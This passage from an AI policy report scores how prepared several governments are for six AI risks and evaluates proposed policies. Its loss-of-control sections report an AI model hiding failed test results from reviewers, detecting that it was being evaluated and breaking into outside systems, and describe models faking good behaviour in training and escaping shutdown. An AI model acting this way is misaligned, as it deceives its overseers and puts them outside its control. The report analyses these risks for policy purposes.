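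The best-supported objection concerns the organisers' influence. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it served to build support for existing policy. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, while critical digital rights groups and trade unions were absent. A moderator cut off a member who raised Israel's use of AI in war. After the early sessions, the organisers worried that members were too critical of AI and changed the choice of experts for the last weekend.

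That last decision casts doubt on one of the panel's published results. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers present these changes as a sign that panels transform attitudes, but their choice of whom to invite may partly explain them.

Petit and Oleart go too far, however, when they treat the members' conclusions as a copy of what large technology companies want. The members called monopolies a danger to democracy, considered a basic income, wanted stricter rules on deepfakes and proposed financial penalties for uses of AI that fail environmental and other criteria. An oversight committee also monitored the process, but did not prevent the change of experts. The Taiwanese ministry had a similar conflict of interest when it asked participants whether its own new evaluation centre should test models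 for information integrity; 87.9% approved. A government could reduce its influence on participants by letting an independent body choose the experts and having both critics and supporters of its policy approve the briefing.

Neither government had to do what the participants asked. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, defended this in Democracy Technologies, saying the panel's aim was "not to replace the role of legislators". Voters can remove a legislator but not a person drawn by lot, so there is a good case for leaving the decision to parliament. Advice can still have large effects. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites Ireland, where, after citizens' assemblies had met, politicians put the central question to all voters in referendums that changed the constitution.

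The Belgian members asked for much less. They wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision makers to do theirs. A legal duty to answer each proposal within a few months and explain any refusal would have met that request without binding anyone to accept the proposals. It would also have obliged the government that took office after the election to reply.

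## Risks that national plans leave uncovered

A citizens' assembly can help a country decide which risks to accept, but the government has to deal with the rest. As of early December 2026, no government can show that it is fully prepared for any of six serious risks: loss of control over AI, the use of powerful models inside a company before release, the release of dangerous open-weight models, the use of AI to seize power, sudden mass unemployment, and dependence on foreign models that can be withdrawn.

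### A test of coverage

A government covers a risk if it meets four conditions:

1. A named public body is responsible for dealing with the risk.
2. The law gives that body the power to act.
3. The body has money and staff for the work.
4. Officials have rehearsed the plan.

Britain met all four conditions when attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions in November. The department was responsible for its own systems and could take them offline without anyone's permission. The government had money for cyber defence, and officials followed a plan they had practised. These measures did not prevent the attack, so a risk can still do harm even when it is covered.

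Bills and promises do not count, because officials cannot use them in an emergency. Research meets only the third condition, since an institute that studies a danger may have no part in responding to it.

### Loss of control

Developers train a model partly by penalising bad behaviour they notice. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that this may stop working when a model is more capable than its trainers, because it could behave well during training and pursue other goals later. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself to other computers and broken into the systems meant to shut it down.

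AISI told the British prime minister in its November letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of test runs that someone was examining it. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. People regained control, so these cases are evidence only of the first steps towards a disaster.

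The EU has come closest to covering this risk. Its AI Office can demand evidence from a developer and restrict a model's sale, and its list of systemic risks includes loss of control. There is no public record of the office practising a response to an escaped model.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the British government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI are involved, but the minister did not say which body would take charge. He was also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses.

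### Models used inside a company

When a developer uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, a hidden flaw could spread to the new model before any outsider has tested either. Managers could also use the unreleased model for their own purposes without the public knowing what it can do.

AI companies' internal use of AI is growing quickly. Faisal reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

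California has gone further than any national government in addressing risks from developers' internal use of frontier AI. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from that use and send summaries to the state's emergency office. The developers write these summaries themselves, so the protection is weak if officials cannot check them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

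The EU has stronger formal powers, but lawyers dispute whether its AI Act applies to a model that a company never intends to sell. Other governments mostly rely on voluntary promises, such as the commitment to internal controls in the White House accord.

### Open-weight releases

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and CFG warns that users can cheaply retrain one to remove its safety restrictions entirely. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a week after release can warn people, but it cannot fix the copies they have already downloaded.

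Governments have little time to prepare, since the open-weight models in AISI's cyber tests were only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones.

The EU has again come closest, because its duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-source developers. But those developers can publish models without prior approval, so a government that wanted full control would need the power to delay publication.

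Such a power would have a real drawback, because hospitals, universities and companies outside the United States benefit from being able to run open-weight models on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. CFG therefore wants research into safeguards that survive retraining, although it accepts that reliable ones may be impossible.

### AI as a means of seizing power

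Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work might obey every order, so a small group could succeed with far fewer supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "human takeover" and distinguish it from a takeover by AI. Safety research could increase the risk of human takeover, because a model that reliably obeys its owner would also obey an owner planning a coup.

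Nobody has yet documented a seizure of power that depended on frontier AI, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. A few companies control the most capable models, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them. The request for the US testing centre to report informally to the White House, covered by PBS News, could let a president's staff learn about a powerful capability before Congress or the courts do, though it is not evidence of abuse.

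British politicians have begun to discuss the subject. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) quotes a description of frontier AI as "also a question of democratic power". The measures Narayan announced that week dealt with cyber defence, incidents and testing, and none would stop a minister from misusing a model.

No government is close to covering this risk. The EU's AI Act bans some uses that would help a government control its population, such as social scoring, in which officials rate people by their behaviour. However, it does not apply to military or national security uses, which would matter most in a coup.

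### A sudden mass loss of jobs

Workers have adapted to new machines before, usually over decades. If AI could do most office work within a few years, many people would lose their income at once and have few similar jobs to move to. CFG adds that governments could lose tax revenue when more people need support, because European countries often tax wages more heavily than profits and much of the profit may go abroad.

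Suppose a call centre pays 1,000 people €30,000 a year each, and the government collects 40% of this in taxes, or €12 million. The company replaces them with voice agents from an American supplier for €10 million a year. It saves €20 million, and a 25% tax on the extra profit brings the government €5 million. Government revenue falls by €7 million. If the government also pays each former employee €15,000 in benefits, it is €22 million worse off, although the economy has become more productive.

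Anthropic's figures show how quickly AI can take over tasks in one highly skilled profession. They do not show that anyone lost a job, and the company may be doing more research with the same people. The main reason to prepare is the speed of change.

Every country in the table below has ministries for employment and taxation, and most pay unemployment benefits, but none has published a plan for job losses on this scale. The closest precedent was the COVID-19 pandemic, when Britain and several other governments paid part of people's wages within weeks, expecting the jobs to return when the emergency ended. After a mass loss of jobs to AI, governments might have to support people for years with less tax revenue.

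### Foreign models that can be withdrawn

A government that adopts a foreign model for tax offices or hospitals may find that it has no replacement if the developer raises its prices or the developer's home government restricts exports during a dispute. Staff who have relied on the model for years may no longer be able to do the work without it.

AISI's loss of access in September was a small example. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. British ministers recovered access through talks with the companies and the US government, including at a meeting of AI developers in Scotland. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption showed that access can stop, but because it affected testing and not public services, it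 doesn't show how much damage a longer withdrawal would do.

Outside the United States and China, Canada has one of the clearer plans for reducing this dependence, with its own language model developer, Cohere, and public money for domestic computing. But the national strategy includes no plan for what to do if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

The EU is also investing in its own computing. According to CFG, the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Europeans could use the gigafactories to run existing open-weight models in an emergency, even if they could not train the best new ones.

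### How the countries score

Each entry below gives the number of the four conditions that a government meets for that risk, followed by the main reason. A dash means the risk hardly applies, because the country develops leading models itself.

| Risk | Britain | China | United States | EU | South Korea | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1: funds testing, response plan unfinished | 0: guidance names the risk, emergency guide omits it | 1: task force handles cases without legal powers of its own | 3: AI Office has powers and staff | 2: ministry has powers, but no model met the criteria in January | 1: funds a small institute, regulator not yet law | 0: strategy omits it |
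| Internal use | 0: tests need the developer's consent | 0: checks apply to public services | 0: federal accord is voluntary | 2: AI Office has staff, but lawyers dispute its power | 1: ministry responsible, power over unsold models unclear | 0: duties announced, not yet law | 0: no duty on developers |
| Open-weight release | 1: funds research on safer models | 0: rules largely exempt open releases | 1: funds tests after release | 3: open models with systemic risk have no exemption | 2: general duties for very large models | 0: no rule in force | 0: no rule in force |
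| Seizure of power | 0: no known plan | 0: regulators answer to the ruling party | 0: no known plan | 1: bans some state uses | 0: law excludes defence and national security | 0: no known plan | 0: no known plan |
| Mass loss of jobs | 0: official scenario, no plan | 0: no known plan | 0: no known plan | 0: no known plan | 0: no known plan | 0: no known plan | 0: targets for new jobs only |
| Withdrawal of foreign models | 1: funds public computing | – | – | 1: funds computing | 1: funds Korean models | 0: no known plan | 1: funds computing |

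Taiwan and Belgium are missing because their cases concern public deliberation, and EU law covers frontier models in Belgium.

The scores are rough. A team of 36 people scores the same as a well-staffed agency, and South Korea's frontier rules score the same whether they apply to one model or to none. The scores also depend on public evidence, and a government may have rehearsed an AI emergency in secret. A zero is therefore a reason for a parliament to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that officials have done nothing.

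No government is publicly known to have met the fourth condition for any of the six risks. This is surprising because a tabletop exercise costs little. Officials could spend a day deciding whom to call if a model copied itself to rented servers, and would probably discover which powers they lacked.

### Why the gaps persist

The most defensible reason for leaving these risks out of national plans is that nobody knows how likely they are. Surveys of experts give different impressions depending on the question, and the answers are too imprecise to base a budget on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. MacAskill and Moorhouse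 cite a question specifically about losing control of AI, for which just over half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Secrecy makes this worse. Companies know the most about their internal use of AI and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Governments also withhold information, as Australia did with the findings of its review into the Medicare breach. Attackers could exploit some of those details, but without them a parliament cannot tell whether the government has a secret plan or no plan.

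Responsibility for some risks is also unclear because it is divided among ministries. Britain's science department has scenarios for loss of control, while the Cabinet Office manages national emergencies. The prime minister has an AI taskforce under the science minister, Lord Vallance, and has announced a Cabinet committee that he will chair himself. The committee could settle disputes between departments, or it could discuss them without resolving them. Responsibility for job losses is even harder to assign, because an AI institute may anticipate the technology but other ministries control taxes and benefits.

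Rivalry between states discourages even governments that accept the danger from slowing AI development. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that President Trump has argued that controlling the pace of American laboratories would give China a significant advantage. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Rivalry is a much weaker reason for having no emergency plan, since a country can rehearse its response without slowing its companies.

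Finally, some governments may not want to address concentration of power, because doing so would limit their own. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That is a good answer to companies holding too much power, but it does not help if an elected government decides to stay in office by force.

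The four conditions can even be dangerous in that case. A well-funded agency with the power and practice to shut down data centres would be useful to a leader who wanted to silence opponents. Bodies the leader does not control, such as courts and an opposition with access to classified information, have to protect against this risk. A parliament could also require several people outside the executive to approve any emergency shutdown that lasts more than a few days.

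### Speculative risks and present harms

Governments have limited money, and criminals already use AI against people. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argued for dealing with such present-day risks first at his party's conference in September. Ahmed reports that he was "much more focused on risks today", above all a long-term rise in cyber threats. He was also concerned about chemical and biological weapons and about models that go beyond their instructions, but he said that the "logical loops" needed to turn these into a threat to human existence were "quite significant and severe". A few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

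Governments have good reasons to put present harms first. Officials can count the results of money spent on them. In two pilot programmes, for example, British government experts used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. No one can tell whether a research grant has prevented an AI takeover. Fraud and fake sexual images also harm people now, and a government that neglected them to prepare for an uncertain catastrophe would lose public support for work on both.

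The argument against preparing for loss of control is weaker than it was two years ago. AI agents have already broken into outside systems without being told to, so officials can plan for a worse version of something that has happened. Much of the work also overlaps with ordinary cybersecurity. Engineers who repair vulnerable software make it harder for both criminals and an escaped model to get in.

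In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason not to wait until the other risks are certain. They expect that once AI matches human researchers, the world could get a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of that decade, and they conservatively project that it will grow ten-million-fold. They accept that drug trials, experiments and a shortage of laboratory equipment would slow some fields, but expect rapid progress in others, such as mathematics and computational biology.

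If AI progress became ten times faster, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of twenty years of progress at the earlier pace. The time between the EU proposing its AI Act and enforcing the rules for frontier models would have covered the equivalent of half a century.

The two philosophers call the resulting decisions "grand challenges". A development qualifies if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate extinction and an ideal civilisation. This very broad category includes swarms of tiny armed drones, new biological weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Nobody can measure expected value precisely enough to apply a 0.1% threshold, so the definition is a poor guide to spending. The claim about speed is more useful because it favours preparations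 that take a long time to build.

Narayan seems to have changed his mind. On 2 December, about two months after his remarks at the conference and after AISI's letter to Burnham, he suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). This shows how quickly an official assessment can change, while new institutions take years to build, though one minister's change of mind does not make extinction more likely.

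Present harms therefore deserve most of the money for now. The other risks should still have a responsible body and a rehearsed plan, which cost so little that they would hardly reduce the budget for fighting fraud.

### What the proposals would cost

The cheapest proposals mainly require officials' time. Naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend, would help in almost any future. So would a duty to report serious incidents, the absence of which is one of the ten gaps that British MPs identified. With both measures in place, officials would hear about a dangerous model sooner and know who should act, though neither measure would stop the model by itself.

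CFG's twenty policy options go much further. Seven need mainly legislation, nine mainly money, and four both. CFG does not give a total cost, but it rates how difficult each option would be to carry out and how much political support it might get. It also describes how valuable each option would be in CFG's five futures. The table shows the number of futures in which CFG considers each option at least important.

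| Policy option | Risk it would mainly address | Difficulty | Political prospects | Important in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund basic AI safety research | Loss of control | Low | Good | 4 of 5 futures |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure | Attacks by people or escaped models | Moderate | Good | 4 of 5 |
| Speed up permits for data centres in special zones | Withdrawal of foreign models | Moderate | Medium | 4 of 5 |
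| Hire AI experts at close to industry pay | All six | High | Medium | 4 of 5 |
| Make open-weight models harder to misuse | Open-weight release | High | Medium | 3 of 5 |
| Develop ways to verify how others train and use AI | Loss of control and internal use | High | Medium | 3 of 5 |
| Protect tax revenue as AI replaces workers | Mass loss of jobs | High | Poor | 3 of 5 |

Safety research looks like the best value for money. CFG says that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, and governments can increase their grants gradually without passing a major law. But the benefit is uncertain, because more funding may not produce a method that works on much stronger models. Special zones for data centres could also cost the state relatively little, since private companies would pay for most of the buildings and chips. The zones would provide computing power, but not necessarily a model as good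 as one a foreign supplier had withdrawn.

Tax reform ranks worst on difficulty and political feasibility, but CFG still wants governments to start it while employment is stable, because they will have fewer choices in a crisis. CFG acknowledges that higher corporate taxes may drive companies abroad and that a tax on AI could discourage businesses from using it, but it does not yet offer a solution to these problems.

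CFG staff and other evaluators rated these options for Europe, so another country might rank them differently. CFG also preferred measures that were politically realistic and useful in many possible futures. That may explain why none of the twenty would directly prevent a government from using AI to seize power, or let officials stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a far more drastic agreement, under which the United States and China would lead an international halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent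 to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The halt would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise build stronger models with the same amount of computing. People could keep using existing AI systems. If it worked, the agreement would reduce several of the six risks by preventing companies from secretly training much stronger models for internal use, keeping new open-weight models below the limit and giving workers more time to adapt.

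It would also have greater drawbacks than any of CFG's options. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, that inspections could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some danger that governments would abuse their control over computing, though they consider this less dangerous than continuing as now.

The agreement would fit only one of CFG's five futures, the one in which the major powers cooperate. CFG's research on verification could make such a deal easier to reach and would still be useful without one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for a halt did not exist. In September 2026 the White House reportedly told other G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules on AI.
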